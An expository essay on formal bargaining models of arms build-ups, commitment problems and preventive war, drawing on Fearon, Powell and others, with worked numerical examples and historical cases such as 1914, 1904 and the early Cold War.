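# Building strength before negotiating: commitment problems in arms control, technology regulation and the AI race

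## What it means to build strength before negotiating

Building strength before negotiating means acquiring a capability before bargaining, in the expectation of better terms. The bargaining may be over limits on that capability or over something else. For example, a navy might start building battleships before a naval conference, a government might enlarge a small nuclear programme before talks about sanctions, and a company might release a new product to millions of people before the regulator has written rules for it. In the race to build the most capable AI systems, some people want their own country or company to get ahead before discussing limits, for the same reason.

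People have long disagreed about whether this works. Supporters hold that rivals concede only to strength. Their slogan, "peace through strength", is current US policy. Cecily Brewer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the latest US security strategy keeps the principle from the 2017 one, and the opening letter of the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) pairs restored American strength with peace. But Brewer paraphrases the principle as saying that a strong America deters others from threatening its interests. The claim that rivals will also make concessions goes further.

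Opponents of building strength before negotiating answer that it makes rivals build up their own strength, attack or refuse to talk. In the spiral model, one version of this argument, an insecure state arms, its neighbour feels less secure, and the neighbour arms in turn or attacks. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) finds this account incomplete because it doesn't explain why the two states could not strike a bargain before fighting.

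Each camp can cite a historical example. Powell (2006) recounts in *War as a Commitment Problem* how Britain and France made ever larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s but still ended up at war. According to Fearon, German leaders ran a serious risk of a general war in July 1914 partly because they feared what Russia's growing military power would lead to.

Much of the disagreement over building strength before negotiating comes from treating four outcomes as one. The first is the terms of the deal, or what each party gives up. The second is the chance that the parties sign a deal at all. The third is the expense and risk of the build-up, since the rival may respond with its own programme or attack before the build-up is complete. The fourth is whether the deal lasts. A state might arm for ten years, come close to war twice, win a treaty on excellent terms and see its rival withdraw three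 years later. Supporters of the build-up would judge it by the treaty's terms, while opponents would point to the years of arming, the near-wars and the rival's withdrawal.

A concession is what a party gives up in an agreement, compared with what it would have had to give up without the build-up. If a state builds a hundred missiles and then scraps them in return for its rival scrapping fifty old ones, only the rival has made a concession, because the builder is back where it started, apart from the money it spent.

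### A bargaining model with numbers

In Fearon's standard model, two sides, A and B, must divide a prize worth 1. They can agree on a split or fight. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. A expects p − c_A from war, so it will accept no smaller share, and B will let A have no more than p + c_B. The shares between these two limits form the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting.

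Suppose A would win with probability 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1. Then both sides prefer any deal that gives A a share between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. Costs are measured relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs even if neither expects much damage. "War" can also stand for other expensive ways of not agreeing, such as a lawsuit or a trade war.

If A then builds until its chance of winning is 0.7, the range moves to between 0.6 and 0.8. Its width stays the same, so in this simple version the build-up changes the terms of a deal but not the chance of reaching one. If the parties settle at the midpoint each time, A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and B concedes the difference of 0.2. The midpoint is just a convenient assumption. If A could dictate the terms, it would get 0.6 before building and 0.8 after, which is the same gain.

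But weapons cost money. If building them costs 0.15, A nets 0.55, a gain of 0.05, while B loses 0.2. B can make the same calculation, and if both build, the odds return to even and each is 0.15 worse off than if neither had built.

| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.30, B 0.55 |
| **A builds** | A 0.55, B 0.30 | A 0.35, B 0.35 |

Whatever the other side does, each side does better by building. It gets 0.55 instead of 0.5 if the other holds back, and 0.35 instead of 0.3 if the other builds. So both build and get 0.35 each, though they would each have got 0.5 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it holds for any building cost below 0.2, the size of the concession at stake. Above that, a side does worse by building even if the other holds back.

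People who favour building first usually have in mind the case where A builds and B does not, while opponents have in mind the case where both build. The arithmetic doesn't determine which case a real dispute will fall into. That depends on whether the rival has the resources to build in response and can do so in time.

Theorists long modeled arms races as repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with arms control as cooperation. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that this leaves out the accumulation of weapons from year to year and the option of using them. That option matters even in the toy example. If both sides foresee a race that leaves them with 0.35 each, each would do better by fighting at once, before either has spent anything, because war at even odds is worth 0.4. (This holds because building costs more than war here. With a building cost of 0.05, both would end at 0.45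 and accept the race.) Similarly, in Fearon's model, two equal states build up to a stable level, or fight at the outset if reaching that level would not be worth the cost.

Arms spending leads to more arms spending even without a war. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) assumes that arms affect how states settle their disputes as well as who would win a war, which gives both sides a further reason to buy them. Buying arms to deter an attack also makes the status quo worth less to the buyer, and Fearon describes the result as a feedback loop.

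### Promises that nobody can enforce

Both sides in the table would sign a pact not to build, but it would be hard to keep because a side that builds secretly gets 0.55 and leaves the other with 0.3. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it, and nobody can enforce it. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell counts the prisoner's dilemma as a classic case.

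Powell also compares the problem to a contract dispute between two firms. Both would rather go to an arbitrator than to court, because litigation is expensive and their chances are about the same either way. But if the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway, arbitration offers little to either firm. Binding arbitration solves this problem, but states have no court that could make their agreements binding in that way.

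They do have verification, the means by which each party checks that the other is complying. If it works fast enough, it removes the gain from cheating. A party that cheats keeps the 0.55 if its rival notices late, but if the rival notices early and builds too, the cheat ends up with 0.35, which is worse than the 0.5 it gave up.

How much warning the rival needs depends on how big a lead an attacker needs. In the simplest version of Fearon's arming model, both states build up to the lowest level at which one extra unit, added before the other can react, is not enough for a successful attack. If an attacker needs three times the defender's weapons, that level is one unit each. It is two each if the attacker needs twice as many, and eleven each if the attacker needs only 1.1 times as many. In a richer version of the model, poor monitoring of breakout (a secret or sudden move to full-speed building)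 also raises this level. States can therefore sometimes still reach a stable balance when verification is weak, but they have to spend more on weapons to do so.

Repeated dealings often help people keep bargains, because anyone who cheats now faces retaliation later. Fearon gives an example where they do not. Two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The one who is shot can't retaliate, so the prospect of future dealings protects neither of them.

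Commitment problems also arise over time, and these can make building strength first dangerous. Suppose A is still at even odds but will soon reach 0.7, and it promises to keep to an even split afterwards. Once A is stronger, war would bring it 0.6, so it would have good reason to demand more than 0.5, and B knows this in advance. Such a change in what each side could get by force is called a power shift. B may respond with a preventive war, an attack made now because B expects to be weaker later. Powell's condition for such a war is, roughly, that power shifts in one period by more than the surplus that peace would save. Fearon stresses that B can have reason to attack even if it doesn't expect A to attack it, because of the peace it would have to accept from a stronger A. In his reading, Russia before 1914 might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held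 it to that promise once it was stronger.

The same difficulty affects bargaining chips, which are capabilities built, or threatened, in order to be given up in exchange for something. Say A has built new weapons and offers to scrap them if B leaves it 0.7 of the prize. Once the weapons are gone, A's chance of winning falls back to 0.5, and B would rather fight than leave A more than 0.6. So A can trade the chip only for a concession that B makes at the same time and cannot easily reverse, such as destroying weapons of its own that take years to replace. Another difficulty is that A has good reason to keep a chip that B would concede a lot to remove.

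Fearon notes that a rising state may still want to limit the sources of its new power, because doing so can avert an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory let the others gain some too, as an example.

### Private information

In Fearon's other main explanation of conflict, two sides may fight even if both would keep a deal that left them better off. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that the other side does not, and they have reasons to misrepresent them. In his illustration, two players can split $100, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If both are sure they would win, each demands at least $80, so they can't agree on a split. Sharing what they know would solve this, but a weak side can boast as easily as a strong one, so boasts aren't persuasive, and revealing real war plans may make them useless.

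His example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Japan had spent a decade on military reform, training and investment. Its chief of staff put its chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, while Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, and Russia made no real ones in return. Japan could not credibly tell Russia how good its army had become, and explaining how it meant to win would have lowered its chances. The decade of building had improved Japan's chances in a war but won it hardly any concessions from Russia.

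Uncertainty about resolve can do similar damage even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose A has reached 0.7 but does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or only 0.02. If A demands 0.72, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.8, B will accept if its costs are high and fight if they are low. A does best to demand 0.8 whenever it thinks B is more than 60 per cent likely to have high costs. The larger demand gives A better terms if B accepts, but it makes a deal less likely.

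These two explanations have different implications for building first. If the problem is private information, a costly and visible programme may help, because a state that was bluffing might not pay for it. Fearon lists building weapons among the ways a state can make claims about its resolve believable, but warns that costly signals can also raise the risk of war. More openness won't help with a commitment problem, because B can already see A's strength growing and objects to the growth itself.

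Researchers have not settled which problem is more common. Powell leans towards commitment because a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and by then the fighters can have little left to learn about each other. But he calls this emphasis a research bet and leaves open how much shifting power matters in practice.

### Why success stories do not settle the matter

In a typical success story, A builds up its strength, the two sides negotiate, and B gives something up. To know what the build-up achieved, we would need to know what B would have given up without it, which nobody can observe. In the example above, A would have had 0.5 without building and used up 0.15 to gain another 0.2. An observer sees only the final 0.7 and could easily credit all of it to the build-up.

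Even a long list of such stories would mislead, because states choose when to build and when to talk. A sensible government builds against rivals that can't match it. If governments choose well, most build-ups on record will be ones the rival didn't match, and they will provide little evidence about what happens when a rival does. If states start talks when a deal is already close, people will credit the earlier build-up for a change that had other causes, such as a new leader or an empty treasury on the other side.

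The choice of cases also adds bias. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, which examines how rivals can wind down an arms competition, draws its examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war. These cases are reasonable for studying how cooperation comes about, but they would be a poor sample for judging how dangerous build-ups are.

Failures are no better as evidence than successes. A war that follows an arms race may have had other causes, and the failure of concessions in the 1930s does not show that Hitler would have accepted a deal if Britain had rearmed earlier. Powell thinks Britain came to believe that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. If so, the terms on offer would never have been enough. *War Is in the Error Term* goes furthest, arguing that if uncertainty is what tips states into war, explaining why a particular dispute ended in fighting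 is about as hopeless as explaining why a particular coin came up heads.

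## Models in which building strength wins concessions

A researcher can use a formal model to compare the same dispute with and without a build-up, which is impossible with historical cases. Several such models support building strength first. In these models, two states choose how much to arm, each sees what the other has, and they settle without fighting on terms that favour the better-armed state. The models differ on how much arming this requires and how long the settlement takes.

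### Dividing a pot by strength of arms

The simplest model comes from economics and is usually called "guns and butter". In it, two states each have an income of 1 and decide at the same time how much to spend on weapons. Whatever they don't spend on weapons goes into a pot that both claim. They divide the pot peacefully in proportion to their weapons, because their chances of winning a war would be in the same proportion.

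If A and B each spend 0.1, the pot holds 1.8 and each gets 0.9. However, A does best by spending about 0.35 when B spends 0.1. This shrinks the pot to 1.55 but gives A 78 per cent of it, or 1.2. B gets only 0.35, a large concession made without any fighting.

B will then want to spend more too. The two stop adjusting only when each spends 0.5, half its income. The pot is then down to 1 and each gets 0.5, though each would have had 1 if neither had bought weapons. Neither can cut back alone without losing more of the pot than it saves. Even a peaceful settlement therefore has a running cost, because the shares depend on arms that both states have to pay for again every year.

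War would be worse than armed peace in any single year. If fighting destroyed a fifth of the pot, each side could expect to get only 0.4. Over a longer period, war can be better. Suppose both sides have armed, and the winner of a war would have both incomes to itself next year with no rival to arm against. Fighting is then worth 1.4 to each side over the two years, while armed peace is worth 1. This assumes that a victory removes the rival for good, which few wars do.

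### How much arming is enough

Weapons last a year in that example, but in Fearon's arming model they accumulate. Each period, both states choose at the same time whether to build one more unit. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, they start the next period with everything they have built so far. A war ends the game. The loser gets nothing from then on, and the winner adds part of the loser's income to its own.

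Equal states stop building once one extra unit would no longer make an attack worthwhile. In one of Fearon's examples, a unit costs half a period's income, conquest raises the winner's income by 80 per cent, and a state's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. Building another unit and attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above about 59 per cent. If each state has one unit, a state that adds a second has a 67 per cent chance of winning. If each has two, adding a third gives it a 60 per cent chance, which is still just enough. If each has three, adding a fourth gives it only a 57 per cent chance, so the race stops.

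The states stop arming at a higher level if they value each other's territory more, if war does little damage, or if a small lead in weapons greatly improves the odds of winning. When Fearon makes the odds more sensitive to weapons in the same example, that level doubles to six units. Two states with three or fewer units each would then rather fight at even odds than pay to build up to six.

In the peaceful version of this race, each state pays for three units and keeps what it had at the start, but wins nothing from the other. A state that failed to build would face attack or coercion, so building spares it from having to make concessions itself. Fearon therefore finds the result for equal rivals largely consistent with the Roman adage that if you want peace, you should prepare for war.

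Concessions appear once one side gets ahead. In the 2011 model the stronger state attacks, but Fearon points out that if the two states could bargain, there would be transfers from the weaker state that both preferred to a fight. His 2018 model, in which arms also affect how states settle disputes, allows for such bargaining. The two states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but what Fearon calls the "war constraint" sets a minimum level of arms for any deal, because below that level one side would do better to attack.

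This floor limits what a state can do with a bargaining chip, because it can trade away only the weapons it holds above the floor. In the 2011 model, negotiators can't prevent the build-up to the stable level, because neither side would be safe below it. Fearon finds that they can help if the stable level drops after both sides have built, for instance because one state has given up its territorial ambitions. Two states with four units each might now be safe with three each, but a state with four could still attack one with three. Neither can cut first, so they have to agree to cut together, and both then save on upkeep.

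### When arms deter and when they are wasted

Upkeep is central to Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993). As Fearon describes the model, two states take turns deciding how much of their income to spend on arms and whether to attack. No arms carry over to the next period, and Fearon compares the spending decision to choosing how many soldiers to employ each year. If peace is possible at all, it holds only within a range of arms levels. Below that range, a state could arm and attack with good odds. Above it, both states are so poor from paying for their armies that they prefer an even chance of winning a war and ending the expense to staying at peace.

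Adding upkeep to Fearon's example illustrates how narrow the band can be. If maintaining each unit costs 1 per cent of a state's income per period, two equal states can stay at peace with four to ten units each. At 2 per cent, any level high enough to deter an attack is too expensive to sustain.

Fearon notes that Jackson and Morelli's 2009 model is similar, except that both states choose their arms simultaneously. Each state has to choose before it sees its rival's choice, so it can easily guess wrong. It wastes money if it builds a deterrent force against a rival that has stayed unarmed, but having no such force may be disastrous if the rival has armed.

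Fearon finds a guessing game of this kind in his own model when one state wants territory (he calls it greedy) and the other wants only security. The greedy state would have no reason to build an army it couldn't use if the other were certain to arm, but the other could save its money if the greedy state were certain not to build. Neither can therefore be predictable, and war breaks out when the greedy state happens to build and the other does not. In the five sets of numbers Fearon tries, this happens in only 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of cases. At least 97 per cent of the time, the security-seeking state builds one unit, the greedy one builds none and the race ends there. The security-seeking state usually ends up with more weapons than the greedy one, but gains nothing from them except not being attacked.

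Two states can both waste money on weapons when neither is greedy for the other's territory but neither can be sure of the other's aims. Fearon derives how suspicious they must be for both to build a second unit of weapons in a simple case where each already has one. With the numbers from the first of his five examples, both build if each puts the chance that the other is greedy above about 13 per cent. A greedy state would also have built, so neither learns anything about the other's aims from its decision to build.

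Better monitoring lowers the stable level of arms, but it can also encourage arming. With better monitoring, a state commits itself to less spending with each round, and Fearon finds that this makes security seekers more inclined to arm on mild suspicion.

### Holding out for the better deal

In all of these models, the states either fight or settle at once. Real arms talks can last for decades, even when both sides would gain from a deal. Fearon (1998) explains this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* with a two-phase game. In the first phase, state A prefers one of two possible deals and state B prefers the other, but both would rather have either deal than none. Each chooses how long to hold out, and whoever gives in first gets the worse deal. Until then, both suffer from having no agreement. In the second phase they carry out the deal, and each can gain temporarily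 by cheating.

The second phase has to come first in the analysis, since nobody will hold out for a deal that won't last. Fearon assumes that if either state catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good. A state then keeps to the deal if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where z is what the deal gives it each year, a is what it would get by cheating, c is what a year without cooperation costs it, Δ is the time the other side needs to notice and respond, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future. Suppose cheating brings in 5 a year, a breakdown costs 0.5 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. An even split, worth 0.5 to each side, holds if cheating comes to light within two years. If the deal leaves one state only 0.1, the other has to catch it within about fourteen months. A state with a lot to lose from a breakdown will put up with worse terms: if the breakdown costs it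 2 a year, the limit rises to about three and a half years. This gives one way in which strength could make lopsided terms last, provided the builder can make life without a deal expensive for its rival.

Patience helps in this phase. A lower discount rate makes more deals enforceable, as theorists of cooperation had long argued. Fearon's new result is that patience does the opposite in the first phase. If neither side gives in at the start, the expected wait is

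(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are the values of the two deals to the state that prefers x, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no deal. The table gives the wait when the better deal is worth 1 a year to a state and the worse deal is worth nothing.

| Discount rate | No deal costs each side 5 a year | No deal costs each side 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 5 years |
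| 5% | 2 years | 10 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 25 years |

The top-left case is Fearon's example, in which the two states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. The wait gets longer as the discount rate falls, because the winner keeps the better terms for as long as the deal lasts, and a patient state values those later years more and minds a year's delay less. A smaller difference between the deals shortens the wait. If the choice is between 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0, the states in the top-left case have the same 63 per cent chance of agreeing within about ten weeks.

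The institutions that make an agreement last also give states more reason to bargain hard over its terms. Fearon finds this pattern in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only just before the US president's authority to sign a deal expired in 1967. In the Uruguay Round of the late 1980s and early 1990s, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

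Whether greater strength wins this contest depends on what each side knows. Fearon counts a state as more powerful if it loses less from having no deal. In a version of his model where each state knows its own loss but not its rival's, the state with the smaller loss holds out longer and gets its preferred deal. If losses range from 1 to 2 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, a state with a loss of 1.8 gives in after just over a year, one with 1.5 after four years and one with 1.2 after eleven. A build-up helps here only if it reduces the builder's loss from the stalemate, and an expensive arms programme may increase it.

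In the model of the drawn-out contest, when both sides know how much waiting harms the other, a side that becomes stronger gets the better deal less often. Each side concedes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. If A becomes stronger and waiting harms it less, B must concede more slowly to keep A indifferent. This odd result may reflect the mathematics more than how governments behave, but it means that the usual claim, that the stronger side wins by waiting, depends on some uncertainty about who is stronger.

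Fearon acknowledges another limitation, that real negotiators can offer compromises. Most models predict that negotiators who can propose any split and have full information will agree immediately, however patient they are. When negotiators have private information, some models predict quick agreement, but in others states with a strong position still hold out for a long time, because a weak state would lose more than it gained by imitating them.

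### Dulles and the early Cold War

Fearon applies the model to the arms competition of the 1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to deal with each other for a long time, so the older theory of cooperation predicts that they would have worked on verification and moved towards a deal.

One explanation is that verification was too hard. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it expected the inspectors to spy. Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that a mouse let into a room with cheese will go for the cheese. Fearon accepts that this mattered. When serious bargaining came, it produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which covered atmospheric tests that each side could detect from outside. Reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to bargain over missiles.

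But Fearon thinks the larger obstacle in the 1950s was that the US government expected better terms if it waited. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the arms race was expensive and that the United States could sustain it longer than the Soviet Union could. In a memo of June 1955, Dulles argued that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely. The resulting bargaining power, he wrote, "should not be cheaply relinquished". That summer he supported the "Open Skies" plan for aerial inspection. In Fearon's account, he did so to divert public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States pursued a race in which it was doing well.

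The memo is good evidence that a senior official reasoned as the model describes, but weaker evidence that the government as a whole did. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist whose history of the talks Fearon relies on, concludes that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine getting. If so, they weren't holding out for better terms. Evangelista also argues that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for institutional reasons, did not regard the race as costly, and that they could block concessions. Fearon doubts that they had a formal veto, but he grants that if Eisenhower could not have prevailed over them, the United States might have kept racing even without Dulles's argument for waiting.

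The case also does not show whether waiting worked. Showing that it did would require comparing the terms of the treaties of the 1960s and 1970s with what Moscow would have accepted in 1955, and weighing any improvement against the cost of the arms race in between. Fearon uses the episode only to explain why there was no agreement.

Fearon also uses the same model to explain why it is hard to draw lessons from negotiations. States that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms, so the negotiations researchers can study are mostly ones where cheating looked manageable. In those, the dispute over terms will seem to be the main problem. A researcher who looked only at them would underestimate how often fear of cheating stops talks from starting.

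### What the results depend on

Arms improve a state's terms only if its rival can see them. In Fearon's arming model, both sides see each other's weapons before deciding whether to attack, and in the pot example they divide the pot according to weapons that both can count. A hidden build-up can still help win a war, as Japan's did in 1904, but it gives a rival that doesn't know about it no reason to concede anything.

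The advantage of attacking first must also not be too large. Fearon's model leaves this advantage out. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) uses a similar model, in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In that model, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small force is then enough to deter. As offence gains, states become worse off for a while and then better off again, though never as well off as under strong defence. On the authors' account, building for safety is less worthwhile in the middle of the range between strong defence and strong offence than when defence is strong.

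Building also has to be slow compared with the rival's reaction. In Fearon's main model, neither state can add more than one unit before the other responds. In another version, one state builds faster than its rival. With the numbers from his first example, a state that builds more than a quarter faster attacks in the first period instead of waiting for a settlement. Arms therefore lead to peaceful concessions only in models where the advantage is fairly small or grows fairly slowly.

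Even when all of this holds and the rival never responds, the build-up can leave the two states with less in total. When A raised its spending from 0.1 to 0.35 in the pot example, it gained 0.3 and B lost 0.55. The difference of 0.25 was spent on weapons that produced nothing. Both would have preferred a deal in which A stayed at 0.1 and B handed over 0.35 from its half of the larger pot, leaving A with 1.25 and B with 0.55. But A could still arm the following year and demand more, and B would have no way to make A keep the deal.

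## Models in which building strength provokes war or prevents a deal

In the models covered so far, peaceful concessions depend on strength growing slowly and visibly. A fast or secret build-up can provoke an attack or keep two sides from agreeing on limits that both would prefer.

### How large and how fast a shift must be

Suppose the prize is now an income worth 1 a year, A is rising and B is declining. If they fight, the winner takes the income from then on, and the war costs each side c a year. An attack now is worth p(now) − c a year to B. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole of this year's income. From next year A will be stronger and will leave B only what B could then get by fighting. So B attacks if

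p(now) − c > (1 − d) + d(p(later) − c)

where p is B's chance of winning and d is the weight of the future. This is a simple form of the condition for preventive war that Powell derives.

Suppose the discount factor d is 0.9, the cost of war c is 0.1, and B's chance of winning will fall from 0.70 to 0.30. Attacking now is worth 0.60 to B and waiting is worth at most 0.28, so B attacks. A could prevent this only by giving B 4.2 times this year's income, which A doesn't have. If B's chance will fall only to 0.68, waiting is worth up to 0.622, and A avoids war by giving B 78 per cent of this year's income.

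Whether a fall leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. The larger fall, from 0.70 to 0.30, need not lead to war if it takes ten years, at 0.04 a year, because A can then concede enough each year to keep B from attacking. The early concessions are large, though. Without any growth, A would have kept 0.40 a year. While it grows, it keeps only 0.04 in the first year, gets back to 0.40 in the tenth and has 0.80 every year after that. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before, A's weighted average is exactly 0.40, the same as without growth. So if B sees the build-up coming and can attack at any point, A gains nothing from it and loses any money it spent on weapons.

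These numbers assume that A collects everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell's general condition uses the assumption most favorable to B, that B collects those savings after the shift, so p(later) + c replaces p(later) − c. The outcomes of both examples stay the same, but B now tolerates a fall of up to 0.24 in one year instead of 0.04. A rising state could therefore grow much faster without provoking war if it could somehow guarantee its rival generous terms later.

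The lack of an enforcer is less of a problem when power isn't shifting. In *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) model a state that can withdraw its offer after the other side accepts it. Acceptance reveals that the other side would lose a lot from war, but the state doesn't then demand more, because a state willing to risk rejection has already asked for the most that such an opponent would give.

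Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations, one of which arises when attacking first improves a state's odds of winning. A state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the rival. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over. If a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first, then under any peaceful split at least one side would do better by attacking. Weapons that make surprise attacks more effective can therefore cause war even between equally strong states.

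The other situation is bargaining over sources of power, such as a mountain pass. Each concession weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. Fearon proved in a 1996 paper that this need not lead to war if power shifts a little at a time. Powell adds that, assuming the same level of destruction as before, fighting is certain only if a single concession shifts the odds of winning by at least 25 percentage points. A state considering trading away a weapon faces a similar problem if its safety depends heavily on that weapon.

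In Powell's model of upkeep, a state may attack a rival that is not growing stronger if it would rather fight once than pay for deterrence forever. Powell quotes a letter that Eisenhower wrote to Dulles in 1953, two years before the Dulles memo on holding out for better terms. Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. In that event, he wrote, the government would have to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate". He never started one, but the letter shows that he doubted the United States could afford deterrence indefinitely, even though he expected it to work.

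### Why the rising side does not limit its own growth

If rapid growth invites an attack, A could agree to grow less. In the example, it could stop once B's chance of winning had fallen to 0.66. B would then accept peace, and A would average 0.40 a year instead of the 0.20 it could expect from war. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models this option. Two states bargain in two rounds over a territory and over the resources that decide who would win a war. Chadefaux proves that they never fight, however large or fast the coming shift in power would have been. A concession of weapons takes effect at once, so B doesn't have to trust A's promises about its later demands.

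Chadefaux's examples include the French minister Choiseul, who in the eighteenth century kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so that Britain would not attack. Another is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. This let Germany's economy grow while giving France early warning of rearmament. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because a state that expects trouble if it builds up may never start, and then there is nothing to negotiate.

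On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered a ten-kilometre withdrawal along the whole German border. Chadefaux cites this as another case of a state limiting its power to reassure a rival, but he adds that General Joffre later reversed the order. A two-round game leaves no time for such a reversal, but in a longer game B would have to consider how quickly A could rebuild.

Chadefaux gives several reasons why bargaining over power may fail. One is that states can't hand over morale, training or knowledge, though he thinks these matter mainly when combined with material forces, which states can reduce. Another is that some capabilities can't be divided into small concessions. A first nuclear weapon changes the odds so much that giving it up may concede too much, while keeping it concedes too little.

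The most serious obstacle is that power often comes from things a state wants for their own sake. China, for example, might be unwilling to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. Chadefaux finds that when the same asset provides both income and strength, war becomes possible if the two sides differ in patience. A patient declining state wants a large share now to protect its future position, and an impatient rising state won't give up income it could enjoy today to keep the peace. He warns that this is hard to test because nobody can observe patience directly.

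Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, describe how a rising state can hold back indirectly by keeping a trade barrier that makes it less worth attacking. The state can remove the barrier at any time, at no cost, but cannot put it back. The "war" in their model can be a trade war, and the winner captures the whole market.

With the earlier numbers, B attacks if the market is open and worth 1 a year. If a barrier cuts the market's value to 0.4, an attack is worth only 0.18 a year to B, because a war would leave the barrier in place for good. B waits instead, because A will open the market next year, once the shift in power is over, and B can expect up to 0.22 by waiting. The barrier has to shrink the market by more than half to have this effect, and A has to prefer the smaller market to a war.

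Liu and Wen use the model to explain why the United States and China cooperated on trade for decades and then began a trade war in 2018. In their account, Chinese trade barriers protected the relationship until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. This is a single case in which much else changed, and they list some of the other changes, including the end of the Cold War and a faster shift in power. Their explanation also relies on everyone having been surprised by how much trade grew after 2001. The model has no such surprises, and in it a rising state that foresaw a costly trade war would have kept its barriers.

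### What a war would have to settle

A war that breaks out because of a commitment problem ought to end when the problem does. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object that the standard models don't explain how fighting ends the problem. In Powell's condition the winner takes everything, so the loser can never again demand more. But by Leventoğlu and Slantchev's count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. If two states can make peace while one of them is still rising, the rise alone can't have prevented peace before.

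They answer the objection with a model in which war is a series of battles and the two sides can settle between them. A side that attacks while the other is standing down is more likely to defeat it outright. Each side could deter this by threatening a long war, but the threat isn't credible because both would want to settle quickly once fighting began. Battles destroy resources, which leaves less to gain from fighting on and makes the threat more credible. Peace becomes possible when both sides are nearly exhausted, sometimes after they have spent more than the prize was worth.

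This explains how a war over a commitment problem could end in a negotiated peace, but in their model the sudden shift in power comes from a surprise attack, so it explains less well why a state would fight a slowly growing rival and then settle with it. If the rival is developing a weapons programme, the attacker may only need to destroy the programme. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, point out that a limited attack of this kind would probably do less damage than a full war but might have to be repeated. The attack would then only delay the commitment problem, which would return as soon as the rival rebuilt.

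### Hidden programmes and uncertain ones

In all these cases B knows that A is growing stronger. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military programmes that a government chooses to start. If the rival can see that choice perfectly, there is no war, because the government won't start a programme that would provoke an attack. If the government can hide the programme, it may hope to present the finished weapon as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

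With the earlier numbers, B might need little evidence to attack. Suppose B receives 0.70 a year if A isn't building. If A is building in secret, B gets 0.70 this year and 0.20 in each later year, an average of 0.25. War is worth 0.60 to B. B does better by attacking once it puts the chance of a secret programme above about 22 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, nearly four in five attacks made at that threshold will hit a state that wasn't building.

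A state that has restrained itself therefore gains a great deal from being able to prove it, but states often prefer to keep their strength uncertain. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study two states that begin with no secrets, invest in arms and then bargain. In a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to leave the other unsure of exactly how strong it is, even though this creates a risk of war. They use the result to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

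As in Fearon's guessing game, each side does worse if it is predictable. If B conceded because it was certain that A had armed, A could save the money and still get the concession, but if B then stopped conceding, A would have a reason to arm. So B has to guess whether A has armed, and will sometimes fight an opponent that is stronger than it thought. This is a serious problem for building first, because revealing a build-up to win concessions may also expose weaknesses and give up the benefits of bluffing.

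Bas and Coe add uncertainty about whether a programme will succeed. In their model, two states bargain while each has some chance of acquiring a new weapon in any given period. They find war more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and long-lasting. In the example, if the weapon would cut B's chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.30, B attacks when A has more than about an 11 per cent chance of getting it in any year. At 5 per cent, B waits, even though A will probably succeed in the end.

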